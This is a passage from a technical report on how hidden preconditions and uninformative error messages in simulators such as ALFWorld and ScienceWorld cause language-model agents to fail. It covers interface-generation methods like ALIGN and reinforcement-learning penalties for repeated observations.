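# Agent-environment misalignment in language-model agents: how hidden preconditions and ordering rules cause task failure

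## What a hidden precondition is, and what "misalignment" means here

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions as well as writing text. Code around the model sends each action to another program, called the environment, and returns the result to the model. The environment might be a household simulator, a set of phone tools or a company database. Every environment has rules about which actions work and when, and agents often fail at a task because they break a rule nobody told them about. Agent-environment misalignment is a mismatch, caused by missing information, between what the agent expects its action to do and what the environment does.

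In this report, "misalignment" refers to a mismatch between an agent and its environment, not to the agent's goals or values. An agent can be trying to do exactly what the user asked and still keep repeating a command that fails because a fridge is closed. In AI safety, the word usually means that a system pursues goals its developers or users do not want.

### The loop of action and observation

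The agent starts with a task and a description of the environment. It chooses an action and receives an observation, which is text describing the result. It repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. A trajectory is the full record of actions and observations in one attempt.

*Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, May 2025) introduced the term agent-environment misalignment. It describes an environment as a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T, a feedback function F and a fixed introductory description I. When the agent takes action a in state s, T(s, a) gives the next state and F(s, a) gives the text the agent receives. Separate functions therefore determine what an action does and what the agent reads about it, so a designer can combine an elaborate T with a very crude F.

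### Preconditions and effects

The vocabulary for rules about actions is much older than language models. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described a problem solver that searches for a sequence of operators, or actions, that transforms an initial model of the world into one in which a given goal can be proved true. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before it can take effect, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Planning researchers still use this scheme, and many write it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues first developed in 1998 for a planning competition.

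In the simplest version a state is just the set of facts that are true at that moment. An action a adds some facts, add(a), and deletes others, del(a). If its preconditions hold in s, the next state is

T(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Classical planning has little need to define what happens when an action's preconditions do not hold, because the planner has all the rules and never puts an illegal action into a plan. A language model usually doesn't have the rules, so it eventually issues an illegal action, and the environment must handle it. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020), an illegal action leaves the state unchanged, so T(s, a) = s, although the agent expected the state to change according to the formula above.

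Preconditions determine which actions are possible, but not which are useful. The PDDL manual makes the same distinction, limiting the language to "the physics of a domain" and leaving advice on how to search for a plan to extensions. In *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners*, Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues (2023) had code-writing models infer each action's preconditions from a few demonstrations, then resampled any proposed action that violated the inferred preconditions. In ALFWorld, this raised the compatibility of one agent's actions with the true preconditions from 56% to 96%, and its success rate from 6% to 23%. A second agent used ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting. Its compatibility rose from 81% to 96%, but its success rate rose only from 44% to 48%. Some failures that appear to come from breaking rules therefore come from poor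 decisions about what to do.

### Worked example: a heated egg on a table

Suppose the task is to put a hot egg on the dining table. The egg is in a closed fridge and the agent starts at a countertop. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on planning with symbolic world models, includes a PDDL file whose actions correspond one to one to ALFWorld's. In plain English, the file's rules for this task are as follows.

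| Action | What must hold before | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the fridge | The agent is at the countertop and not at the fridge | The agent is at the fridge and no longer at the countertop |
| Open the fridge | The fridge is a thing that opens; the agent is at it; it is closed | The fridge is open |
| Take the egg from the fridge | The egg is portable; the agent is at the fridge; the egg is in it; the agent's hands are empty; the fridge is open | The agent holds the egg, which is no longer in the fridge |
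| Go to the microwave | The agent is at the fridge and not at the microwave | The agent is at the microwave and no longer at the fridge |
| Heat the egg with the microwave | The egg is heatable; the microwave is a heating tool; the agent is at it; the agent holds the egg | The egg is hot |
| Go to the table | The agent is at the microwave and not at the table | The agent is at the table and no longer at the microwave |
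| Move the egg to the table | The agent holds the egg; the agent is at the table; the table is open or has no door | The egg is on the table and the agent's hands are empty |

That makes 21 conditions for seven actions. Four are fixed properties of things (the fridge opens, the egg is portable and heatable, the microwave heats). Most of the rest depend on what the agent has already done, and these determine the order. The agent must open the fridge before it can take the egg. It must take the egg before walking to the microwave, because after that it is no longer at the fridge. It must heat the egg before putting it down, because it has to be holding the egg to heat it. Only one order of these seven actions works. That order follows from the preconditions and effects, so nobody had to write a separate rule such as "take before heat".

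The goal itself includes none of this. *NeSyPr* (2025) prints the formal goal of a related task, putting a hot egg in a garbage can. That goal requires only that some egg be hot and in a receptacle of the right type.

The microwave row differs from a real kitchen, where a person opens the microwave, puts the egg in, closes the door and starts it. In this file the agent holds the egg while heating it, and the door doesn't matter. Two sets of instructions for ALFWorld agents are consistent with this. The prompt in *StateFlow* (2024) tells the agent that it need not open the microwave or put the object inside, and the tips in *O3D* (2023), which a language model distilled from logged interaction data, tell it not to open the microwave at all. But *KnowAgent* (2024), which also gives its agent rules for this kind of task, states that the object must be in or on the receptacle before the agent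 can heat it. Under the rules in *SCOPE*, an agent that followed this advice would put the egg down and then be unable to heat it, because holding the egg is a precondition for heating it.

Other simulated kitchens have different rules. In a household domain from *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), the robot can heat food in a microwave only if the food is in a small dish and the door is closed, and it can't pick the food up once it is hot. GPT-4 drafted the preconditions for heating food, and the annotations on its draft mark two as wrong and one as missing. In *SCOPE*'s file for VirtualHome, another simulator, the agent has two hands and needs a free one to open anything, a requirement absent from its ALFWorld file. An agent can make a sensible first guess from general knowledge about kitchens, but it still has to learn these rules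 because they are conventions chosen by programmers.

### When a precondition is hidden

A hidden precondition is one that neither the instructions nor the error messages state. The same rule can be hidden in one experiment and visible in another, depending on what the agent gets to read. An ALFWorld prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten skills, such as "heat [object] with [object]", and gives the form of each command without its conditions. ALFWorld can also supply a list of the currently legal commands, and *Multi²* (2026) points out that this makes the constraints explicit. An agent with that list can still choose badly, but it no longer has to guess whether it can open the fridge from across the room.

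Liu and colleagues call everything that stands between agent and environment the interface, and split it into three functions.

- f_info turns the basic description I into the description that the agent reads at the start. This is the place to state that the agent must go to a receptacle before opening it.
- f_act turns the agent's output into a command that the environment can execute, or into an "invalid" symbol if it cannot parse the output. Some versions of ALFWorld use "put" where others use "move", and an f_act could translate one into the other.
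- f_obs turns the raw reply into the observation that the agent reads. Its inputs are the true state, the command and the raw reply, so it can in principle explain a failure that the raw reply leaves unexplained.

Liu and colleagues define agent-environment misalignment as a discrepancy between the next state the agent expects and the actual next state, T(s, a), where a is the command that reached the environment. The agent bases its expectation on the description and the observations it has read. The discrepancy counts as misalignment only if the interface caused it by conveying too little information.

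They name two mechanisms. Under-specified constraints are preconditions that T enforces but f_info leaves out, so the agent starts with a wrong picture of the rules. State aliasing happens when f_obs gives the same observation for different situations, so the agent cannot tell them apart. The two make each other worse, because an agent missing a rule could learn it from a clear error message, and an agent that knew all the rules could often work out what an ambiguous message means.

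The observations that go into the agent's expectation include the reply to the action itself. Read literally, the definition therefore doesn't count a wrong guess as misalignment if the reply corrects it, because the agent's picture then matches the state again. The definition's clause about cause also excludes failures that stem from the agent's own errors or limitations, such as forgetting the task halfway through. ALIGN, Liu and colleagues' method for rewriting interfaces, has a language model examine failed attempts, and its instructions include a verdict of "No Misalignment" for such failures.

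### One message for four errors

The third action of the egg task, "take egg 1 from fridge 1", can fail for four reasons under the file in *SCOPE*, leaving aside whether the egg is portable, which is fixed.

| What is wrong | What the agent should do | Reply in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is not at the fridge | Go to the fridge | "Nothing happens" |
| The fridge is closed | Open it | "Nothing happens" |
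| The agent already holds something | Put that thing down | "Nothing happens" |
| The egg is not in the fridge | Search elsewhere | "Nothing happens" |

If the four causes are equally likely, a message that named the cause would carry two bits of information about it, but the message they share carries none, so the agent learns only that something went wrong. In the best case, it tries the remedies one at a time and needs two and a half tries on average. The real situation is worse because the remedies have preconditions too. An agent that correctly guesses that the fridge is closed, but tries to open it from the countertop, gets "Nothing happens" again and may well conclude that the door was not the problem. Two conditions can also fail at once. If the fridge is closed and the agent is holding a mug, putting down the mug is the right move, but the next attempt to take the egg produces the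 same reply as before.

A careful agent could rule out several of the four causes from its own trajectory, because ALFWorld confirms successful actions, mentions on arrival that a fridge is closed, and has an inventory command that lists what the agent is carrying. This makes the clause about cause hard to apply. If one agent works out the answer from its trajectory and another gets stuck, it is unclear whether the interface was at fault for the second failure. The most direct check is to keep the agent fixed, replace only the message, and see whether the next action improves. If it does, the missing information mattered for that agent, though a more capable one might have managed without it. Misalignment therefore seems better understood as a relation between a particular agent and a particular interface, with degrees, than as a defect that an environment has or lacks.

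### Where the idea comes from

The idea of aligning an agent with its environment predates the term. In *Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment* (February 2024), Yang, Liu and colleagues argued that agents should align with human intentions, with environmental dynamics, and with their own constraints, such as a budget of money or time. They place preferences and safety concerns under human intentions, and the environment's "operation laws" under environmental dynamics. This separates values from rules, as a discussion of agent-environment misalignment must. The paper shares three authors with the one by Liu and colleagues, which does not cite it.

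The earlier paper does not quite describe hidden preconditions, though. Yang and colleagues name three sources of difficulty in an environment's dynamics: the agent sees only part of the state, the rules change over time, or chance plays a role. Their survey of benchmarks lists ALFWorld as partially observable, with no change over time and no chance. But an agent that saw all of s, including every door and egg in the kitchen, could still be unaware of a rule in T, such as that the microwave heats only what the agent is holding. The papers' remedies also differ. Yang and colleagues want agents to become more aware of how their environment operates, while Liu and colleagues keep the agent the same and change what it reads.

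*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar phrase, "Agent-Learning Environment Misalignment", for a different problem, in which the support an agent gets during training fails to keep up with its changing weaknesses.

### Four ways to break a rule

Studies of agents that break rules cover at least four situations, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

In the situation Liu and colleagues had in mind, nobody states the rule, and the environment's reply when the agent breaks it explains little. "Nothing happens" is the plainest example, but a reply can also be specific and misleading. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that has to find the price of a flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook. It guesses the airport codes instead of looking them up, and the tool answers "No available route for the given airports". The agent concludes that there is no such flight and gives up.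 The hidden rule is that the agent must look up the codes before it queries the price, but the message reads as a statement about which routes airlines fly.

An environment can also leave a rule unstated but report clearly when an agent breaks it. The system in *SCOPE* includes a validator, a program that checks a plan against a symbolic model of the world before any action runs. It returns the position of the failing action, the type of error and the exact facts that are missing. An agent that reads "you are not at the fridge" can repair its plan at once, having lost one attempt. That loss matters little in a simulated kitchen, but it can be serious when steps are limited or the failed attempt has consequences.

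Agents sometimes break rules that are in their instructions or are public knowledge, like the rules of chess. Hu and colleagues report that most invalid tool calls violate a constraint already stated in the tool's schema, the formal description of its arguments. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, this is not misalignment, because the information was available. The distinction is not sharp, because a rule on page forty of a manual is technically available but easy to miss, and repeating it at the right moment may help. Still, if an agent breaks rules it can recite, better documentation alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

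The last situation is a silent violation, in which the action breaks a rule but succeeds, and the reply reports only the success. The seven-step plan for the egg contains one if the household wants its fridge kept shut. The agent opens the fridge, takes the egg and never closes it. No action in the plan requires the fridge to be closed afterward, so nothing fails. An interface that only rewords the environment's replies could not help, because there is no error to reword. It would have to check the environment's state against the rule. A benchmark that checks only for a hot egg on the table would score the attempt as a success.

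## ALFWorld: one error message for every broken precondition

ALFWorld combines ALFRED, a collection of household tasks for a simulated robot that works from images, with TextWorld, an engine for text adventure games. Shridhar and colleagues rebuilt ALFRED's rooms as text games, so an agent can type "open fridge 1" instead of steering a robot's arm. ALFWorld has six types of task and 120 rooms, divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms.

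| Task type | Example | Unseen test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Put a plate on the coffee table | 24 |
| Examine in light | Examine a book under the lamp | 18 |
| Clean and place | Clean a knife and put it in the drawer | 31 |
| Heat and place | Heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | 23 |
| Cool and place | Cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine | 21 |
| Pick two and place | Put two pencils in a drawer | 17 |

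"Unseen" means that none of the 3,553 training tasks take place in the same rooms as the test tasks. Each of the 134 test tasks accounts for about three quarters of a percentage point.

### Commands and replies

Each game starts with a list of the room's receptacles, ALFWorld's term for things that can hold objects, such as a fridge or a desk. The agent can go to a receptacle, open or close it, take an object from it or put one there. It can also heat, cool or clean an object, switch on a lamp, examine something, or check what it is carrying. The agent usually has 50 steps.

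Each kind of successful command has its own reply. After "open microwave 1", the agent reads something like "You open the microwave 1. In it, you see a mug 1." But every command with an unmet precondition returns "Nothing happens.", as in the egg example, and so does a command that changes nothing in the room.

The following trajectory is hypothetical. The task is to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the saltshaker is in cabinet 2, which is closed.

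| Step | Command | Reply | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | You arrive at countertop 1. On the countertop 1, you see a mug 1, and a plate 2. | The agent is at the countertop |
| 2 | examine cabinet 1 | Nothing happens. | The agent has not walked to cabinet 1 |
| 3 | examine cabinet 2 | Nothing happens. | The agent has not walked to cabinet 2, where the saltshaker is |
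| 4 | examine cabinet 1 | Nothing happens. | Same as step 2 |
| 5–50 | The same two commands in turn | Nothing happens. | No change; the attempt ends in failure |

Liu and colleagues report that agents take "Nothing happens." to mean that a place is empty. On that reading, step 3 makes sense, because the agent would think cabinet 1 was empty and try the next one. If it had walked to cabinet 2, it would have seen that the cabinet was closed, and it would have found the saltshaker by opening it.

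Real attempts fail in much the same way. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes an agent that fails to put a cloth in a cabinet, then repeats the command for more than 30 steps until the attempt ends. In a trajectory from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent has to put a clean cloth on a countertop but picks up a hand towel, which fills its only hand. When it later finds the right cloth and tries to take it, nothing happens. It tries other objects with the same result, and can't tell from the reply whether its hand is full or the objects are fixed in place.

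Misalignment depends on what the agent expects, which is hard to observe directly. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, came close to measuring it by asking models to predict ALFWorld's reply to each of four possible actions, one of which could not work. Llama-3.1-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail, even though its prompt listed "Nothing happens." as a possible reply. When the models scored the four actions without predicting replies, Llama chose one that could not work 20.7% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.6% for Gemma-4-31B. The larger models evidently know or guess most of ALFWorld's rules, so the same interface leaves a wider gap between expected and actual behavior for a small model than for a large one.

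### Changing one message

Liu and colleagues tested how much the uninformative reply hurt performance by changing it for one kind of mistake. Their agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, run at temperature 0, so it always picked the most probable next word. The prompt listed 13 commands and no preconditions. When an attempt to examine a receptacle would have returned "Nothing happens.", the agent instead received "You need to first go to receptacle before you can examine it." All other failed commands still returned "Nothing happens." The success rate rose from 13.4% to 31.3%, or from 18 tasks to 42.

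The model, the tasks and the simulator's rules were the same in both conditions, so the message caused the improvement. At least 24 of the original failures were therefore not due to a fixed limit on the model's abilities, since it could complete those tasks when given one more sentence to read.

The reason the sentence helped is less clear. It identifies the unmet condition, but it also supplies the next command. The agent may also learn a rule that applies to other commands, since an agent that has to walk to a cabinet before examining it can guess that it must do the same before opening it. The sentence also interrupts a stretch of identical text that may have encouraged the model to repeat itself. Liu and colleagues do not report a control condition with a new but uninformative message, which would have helped to separate these effects.

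There is some evidence that variety alone can help. Shridhar and colleagues noticed in 2020 that their agent, a much smaller model called BUTLER, tended to repeat failed commands. They had it generate alternatives after each failure and try up to five until one worked. This raised its success on unseen tasks from 22% to 37% without any explanation of the failures. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a study of agents solving a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox, found fewer action loops (sequences of at least three actions that occur at least twice in one trial) when the observations were noisier.

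Other experiments suggest that the information itself helps. In Chen and Chen's study, adding a neutral sentence to each possible action changed the accuracy of the models' choices by at most 1.1 percentage points, while adding the action's true result raised it by 8.1 to 11.0 points. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) compared error messages in TextWorld. Messages with the values needed for a repair raised success by 42 to 44 points over raw diagnostics, and it made almost no difference whether those values appeared in labelled fields or ordinary prose. So the information probably accounts for most of the effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment too, although that experiment alone cannot establish this.

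The new message might have helped less with a different prompt. The prompt used here ends with the suggestion to "Begin by examining the environment", and an agent that follows this literally will make the mistake that the message corrects. The experiment also does not explain the other 92 failures, some of which may involve mistakes that still returned the old reply, such as trying to open a fridge from across the room.

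### Counting runs of invalid actions

A success rate gives no indication of how an agent spent its steps. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured the share of actions that belong to a run of invalid ones:

C = (actions in runs of two or more consecutive invalid actions) / (all actions).

Suppose an agent takes ten actions and the second, fifth, sixth, seventh and ninth are invalid. Half of its actions are invalid, but only the fifth to seventh form a run, so C is 30%. C doesn't count a single mistake followed by a valid action, so it reflects how well an agent recovers as well as how well it knows the rules.

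The paper compares the original interface with one generated by its method, ALIGN, which states rules at the start and explains failed actions. All five agents use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The vanilla agent outputs a command directly, while ReAct reasons in writing first. Self-Consistency takes a majority vote over several samples, Self-Refine criticizes its own answers, and Planning divides the task into parts. The second environment, ScienceWorld, is a text simulator for school science experiments.

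| Agent | ALFWorld, original | ALFWorld, ALIGN | ScienceWorld, original | ScienceWorld, ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 77.91% | 26.59% | 49.12% | 24.47% |
| ReAct | 82.23% | 38.63% | 46.61% | 29.99% |
| Self-Consistency | 77.71% | 15.08% | 51.10% | 31.51% |
| Self-Refine | 90.38% | 45.84% | 58.02% | 29.48% |
| Planning | 74.09% | 19.14% | 68.67% | 20.94% |
| Average | 80.46% | 28.51% | 54.70% | 27.28% |

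The averages are those in the paper, although the five ALFWorld figures for ALIGN actually average 29.06%.

With the original interface, four fifths of all actions in ALFWorld were part of a streak of invalid actions. Self-Refine did worst, visiting only one location per task on average. Its criticism of its own answers did not make up for the missing information.

Anything that raises the success rate tends to lower C, because a stuck agent keeps adding invalid actions until its steps run out, whereas a successful one stops. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that an agent solved with both interfaces. On those ALFWorld tasks, the vanilla agent needed an average of 34.0 steps with the original interface and 17.7 with ALIGN, so ALIGN saved steps even where it did not change the outcome. C also treats sending the same command five times the same as trying five different remedies, although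 trying different remedies is a reasonable response to an ambiguous reply.

### A penalty for repeated observations

Another approach is to keep the error message unchanged and train the model to trigger it less often. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and an algorithm makes the actions that earned reward more likely. Their agent received a reward for completing the task and a small penalty each time it got an observation it had already seen in the same attempt.

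Let s_t be the set of different observations so far and o_{t+1} the next one. The penalty term is

r_t = −γ if o_{t+1} is in s_t, and 0 otherwise.

Two observations count as the same only if their text matches exactly. Dupty and colleagues set the penalty γ to 1/40 of the reward for success. A penalty of 1/10 made training unstable, and one of 1/100 had no visible benefit.

If an attempt contains L observations and D of them are repeats, the agent has seen L − D different ones, and its total penalty is −γD. For attempts of a fixed length, minimizing the penalty is therefore the same as seeing as many different things as possible. The number of repeats also limits the entropy H of the observations, which measures how evenly they are spread over different texts:

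log L − ((D + 1)/L) log(D + 1) ≤ H ≤ log(L − D).

Both limits fall as D grows.

The agent can learn preconditions from this penalty, which doesn't refer to them, only because of two assumptions about the environment: every action with an unmet precondition returns the same observation, whatever the action or situation, and a failed action leaves the state unchanged.

In the egg task, the agent tries to open the fridge from the countertop and gets the reply "Nothing happens." There is no penalty the first time. It then walks to the fridge and tries to take the egg through the closed door. This is a different mistake, but the reply is the same, so the agent is penalized. Every later broken precondition in that attempt also brings a penalty of 1/40 of the reward for success, so training discourages all of them, not just repeating one command. By the second assumption, the agent loses nothing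 by avoiding such actions, because they neither change the room nor reveal more of it.

The first assumption describes a pure case of state aliasing. The identical error messages that keep an agent from diagnosing its mistakes also allow this penalty to detect them. If each message named the cabinet in question, an agent could try to examine five cabinets from across the room, read five different messages and incur no penalty. Combining the penalty with more informative messages would therefore require another way to detect failed actions.

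The argument from the second assumption is slightly too strong. A failed action can be informative even when the reply is not new, because a careful agent narrows down the cause by trying one remedy after another. The penalty discourages this, which makes sense when the model can learn the rules over thousands of practice attempts, but makes much less sense when it has to work them out in a single attempt in an unfamiliar environment.

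### With and without the penalty

To isolate the effect, Dupty and colleagues trained two agents with identical settings except that one had γ = 0, and tested both after 100 training steps. These are the results for 128 attempts in unseen rooms.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Actions with preconditions satisfied | 67.8% | 81.9% |
| Violations after the first, per attempt | 10.12 | 5.09 |
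| Violations followed by a legal action (recovery) | 50.8% | 64.2% |
| Observations that repeat an earlier one | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Target object found | 64.8% | 85.9% |

The results in familiar rooms were similar. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

In one of the test games, both agents had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and both began by picking up the mug. The agent trained with the penalty finished in eight steps. The other went to the sink and then kept trying to go to where it already was, which ALFWorld doesn't allow. Of its 50 steps, 31 returned "Nothing happens." At least 30 of those were repeats, so the penalty for this attempt would have been about three quarters of the reward for a success.

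At every step, however, the prompt in this experiment listed all currently legal actions and instructed the agent to choose one, so the preconditions were not really hidden. The agent without the penalty still chose an action that wasn't on the list about a third of the time. The penalty may mainly have taught the other agent to use the list. Shridhar and colleagues had also given agents a list of candidate commands in their early experiments. Those agents overfitted quickly, failed to learn preconditions, and scored zero when moved to the visual simulator. An agent can choose a legal action from a list of legal commands without learning why other commands are missing from it.

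### Trained agents and their remaining violations

After 300 training steps, Dupty and colleagues compared their agent with one they had trained using GiGPO, an existing reinforcement-learning method for agents. In familiar rooms, their agent succeeded in 95.3% of attempts and the GiGPO agent in 89.1%. The gap was wider in unseen rooms, 94.5% to 82.8%. But in familiar rooms, the two agents satisfied preconditions about equally often.

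| Action | GiGPO: satisfied (number of actions) | With penalty: satisfied (number of actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | 98.6% (1,311) | 98.3% (929) |
| Take | 93.6% (202) | 100.0% (183) |
| Put | 99.4% (176) | 92.2% (179) |
| Open | 98.9% (95) | 99.4% (171) |
| Examine | 66.7% (9) | 80.9% (47) |
| Clean | 100.0% (28) | 96.8% (31) |
| Heat | 100.0% (12) | 100.0% (11) |
| Cool | 100.0% (17) | 100.0% (17) |
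| Use | 100.0% (30) | 100.0% (14) |
| All, including close and look | 98.0% (1,883) | 97.4% (1,584) |

The penalty made the agent better at taking objects and worse at putting them down, with no gain overall. The clearest difference is that the agent with the penalty repeated the exact command that had just failed 10 times, compared with 19 times for GiGPO's agent. The published percentages imply that the agent with the penalty broke a precondition at least once in 18 of its 128 attempts, compared with 11 for GiGPO. This fits the design, which doesn't penalize the first violation in each attempt.

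In familiar rooms, the penalized agent followed 92.5% of its violations with a legal action, compared with 88.9% for GiGPO. In unseen rooms, it did so after 64.6% of violations, compared with 78.1% for GiGPO. These percentages come from small numbers of violations, but they give little support to the idea that the penalty makes a fully trained agent better at recovering.

Another table in the paper suggests a much larger difference in repetition, with 45.31% of steps repeated for GiGPO and 11.53% with the penalty, in attempts averaging 32 and 22 steps. In the detailed logs from familiar rooms, the repeated-observation rates are 16.7% and 8.7%, in attempts averaging 14.7 and 12.5 steps. The table's measure also counts repeated actions, but this cannot explain why its attempts were so much longer. The logs seem more reliable because their measures are more precisely defined.

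### Failures without broken preconditions

In familiar and unseen rooms combined, these two trained agents failed 49 of 512 attempts, although about 97% of their actions satisfied the preconditions. The published rates are enough to calculate how many of these failures occurred because the agent did not find the object.

| Agent and rooms | Failed attempts | Target object never found |
|---|---|---|
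| GiGPO, familiar | 14 | 11 |
| GiGPO, unseen | 22 | 15 |
| With penalty, familiar | 6 | 4 |
| With penalty, unseen | 7 | 3 |

An agent that never sees the egg cannot heat it, so unsuccessful searches account for 33 of the 49 failures.

GiGPO's agent often revisited the same places during these searches. In its 14 failed attempts in familiar rooms, each 50 steps long, 72% of the observations (about 500) were repeats. It made only 37 violations in all 128 attempts, so legal actions must have produced more than 90% of those repeats. For the agent with the penalty, 27% of the observations in failed attempts were repeats, and it was mostly still searching new places when it ran out of steps.

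An agent can therefore loop even when its commands are legal and the replies are informative. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) prints a trajectory in which an agent looking for a pencil examines the same desk about half a dozen times. Each of these commands is legal and each reply lists the pencil, so a better error message could not prevent the loop.

A more likely explanation is that the agent forgets what it has already tried. *ARLArena* (2026) found that in failed ALFWorld attempts, agents often walk around for long stretches and handle few objects, and suggests that they lose track of what they have checked. Chen and Chen have more direct evidence from a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 81.3% of the 134 unseen tasks when it chose each action by scoring a few candidates. When it could also see the true result of every candidate before choosing, so that no precondition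 among them was hidden, it still solved only 88.8%. A simple reminder of what it had last seen at each place, or that it had not been there yet, raised its success by 6.0 points, most of the 7.5-point gain from seeing the results. The reminder contained no rules, only things the agent had already read or done in the same attempt.

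## ALIGN: telling the agent the rules and why its actions failed

Adding one error message more than doubled an agent's success rate in ALFWorld, but a person had to spot the mistake and write the message. ALIGN (Auto-Aligned Interface Generation) uses language models to do both. They read an agent's failed attempts, look for unstated rules that the environment enforces, and write a small Python program that runs between the agent and the environment. This requires no changes to the agent or the environment's own code.

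Researchers had already built interfaces by hand, including one designed for language models in SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent. Liu and colleagues object that this work is slow, usually fits only one environment, and makes agents harder to compare, because a higher score may come from a better agent or just a better interface.

### From a failed attempt to a tested fix

ALIGN has two components. The Analyzer looks for mismatches between what the agent expects and what the environment does, and the Optimizer writes code to remove them. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 did most of this work and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the code.

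1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks. In the first round, the interface passes everything through unchanged.
2. The Analyzer reads the failed trajectories, the current interface and the mismatches found so far, and proposes new ones.
3. The Analyzer tests its proposals in the simulator.
4. The Optimizer rewrites the interface, runs it in the simulator, and revises it until the mismatches are gone.
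5. The agent attempts the training tasks again, and its remaining failures go back to the Analyzer.

The process ends when the agent stops failing, when the Analyzer finds nothing new, or after a set number of rounds (eight for ALFWorld). The interface then stays the same for the test tasks.

In step 3, the Analyzer can send any action to the simulator, overwrite the simulator's reply, and see what the agent would do next. For example, it can test whether the agent is missing the rule that it must walk to a cabinet before opening it. The Analyzer sends "open cabinet 1" from across the room and confirms that nothing happens. Then it replaces the reply with a fuller message and asks the agent for its next action. If the agent now walks to the cabinet, the message supplied information the agent lacked. This test is close to the direct check for misalignment described earlier, but it covers one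 action rather than the whole task.

ALIGN also requires an environment that can be reset to its starting state on demand. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) has the same requirement, because it tests each hypothesis in a fresh copy of the task. This is possible in a simulator but not with a live bank account.

The Analyzer records each mismatch in a fixed format. The example below is for WebShop, a simulated online shop, and its entries are based on the rule and the message in the finished interface.

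| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of action | Click |
| Action | Click "Buy Now" while on a product's description page |
| Agent's intention | Buy the product it has just read about |
| Environment's rule | Buying works only from the product's main page |
| Sufficient feedback | The agent can buy only from the main page and should go back there first |
| Kind of fix | New logic in the interface |

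Liu and colleagues also ran ALIGN on ALFWorld without experiments. To give this version a fair chance, they had the models draft six sets of mismatches and six interfaces in every round and pick the best of each. The agent's success rate rose from 13.43% to 22.39% after one round, then fell to zero after the second and stayed there. With more random sampling, it went from 13.43% to 23.88%, then to 1.49%, then to 0.75%. The agent could solve 13% of the tasks with no interface, so the untested code must have made the game worse. A likely reason is that every command passes through the interface, so a single bug can block all of them.

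The analysis and testing don't need an expensive model. When GPT-4.1-mini did both, the resulting interface raised the same agent to 64.93%, slightly more than the original set-up. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that powered the agent, could not do this work. Over three runs, it proposed 290 mismatches and finished testing none. Generating an interface for ALFWorld cost about $9.40.

### What the two functions do

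The interface consists of two Python functions. InferRules returns a text that the agent reads before its first action. WrapStep receives each action, determines what to send to the environment, and produces the observation that the agent receives.

In ALFWorld, the printed InferRules text includes the rules that the agent must go to a receptacle before opening it and must open a closed container before taking anything out. WrapStep runs "look" and "inventory" before each command to find out where the agent is and what it is carrying, so it can reply that the agent is in the wrong place. If a command fails for a reason WrapStep can't identify, it suggests checking the prerequisites, which gives the agent little more information than "Nothing happens."

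At least one of the rules is false. In the printed text, the steps for heating food are to put it in the microwave, close the door and use the microwave. An agent that followed these steps would fail, because in ALFWorld it has to be holding the food to heat it. ALIGN tests the mismatches it has identified, but evidently none of those tests exposed this mistake.

*ScienceWorld* (2022) describes a simulator with its own engines for scientific processes such as heat and electricity. The simulator has 30 types of task on 10 topics, according to *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025). Its error messages have the same weakness as ALFWorld's. In a trajectory from *Multi²*, an agent standing outdoors tries to open a door to the living room and then a door to the foundry. Both times it gets the message "No known action matches that input", which reads as if the agent had misspelled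 the command.

ScienceWorld also has a more dangerous rule about the command "focus on", which agents use to indicate the object that a task is about, such as a substance they have just made. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) says the command is irreversible and that using it too early or on the wrong object usually ends the attempt with a large penalty. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) notes that in tasks that ask for a particular kind of object, the simulator marks the attempt as failed if the agent first focuses on something that doesn't qualify.

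The ScienceWorld interface printed in the ALIGN paper looks for the required object in the task description and blocks most attempts to focus on anything else. The agent reads an explanation and continues, so a mistake that would have ended the attempt now uses up one step. This helps the agent much more than a clearer error message would. Liu and colleagues describe their interfaces as leaving the transition function T unchanged, which is true of the simulator's code but not of the transitions the agent experiences.

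They did check part of this. Their 20 interfaces, one for each combination of five agents and four benchmarks, contain 87 places where the code calls the environment. None of these calls replaces the agent's action with a different one to carry out what the agent intended. However, 17 of them add steps to inspect the situation or move the agent, and counting calls can't show how often an interface withholds an action.

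The filter can also block correct actions. Some ScienceWorld tasks ask the agent to find, say, a non-living thing and include the instruction "First, focus on the thing." The printed code would treat "thing" as the name of the required object and refuse a correct command such as "focus on table".

### Results on four benchmarks

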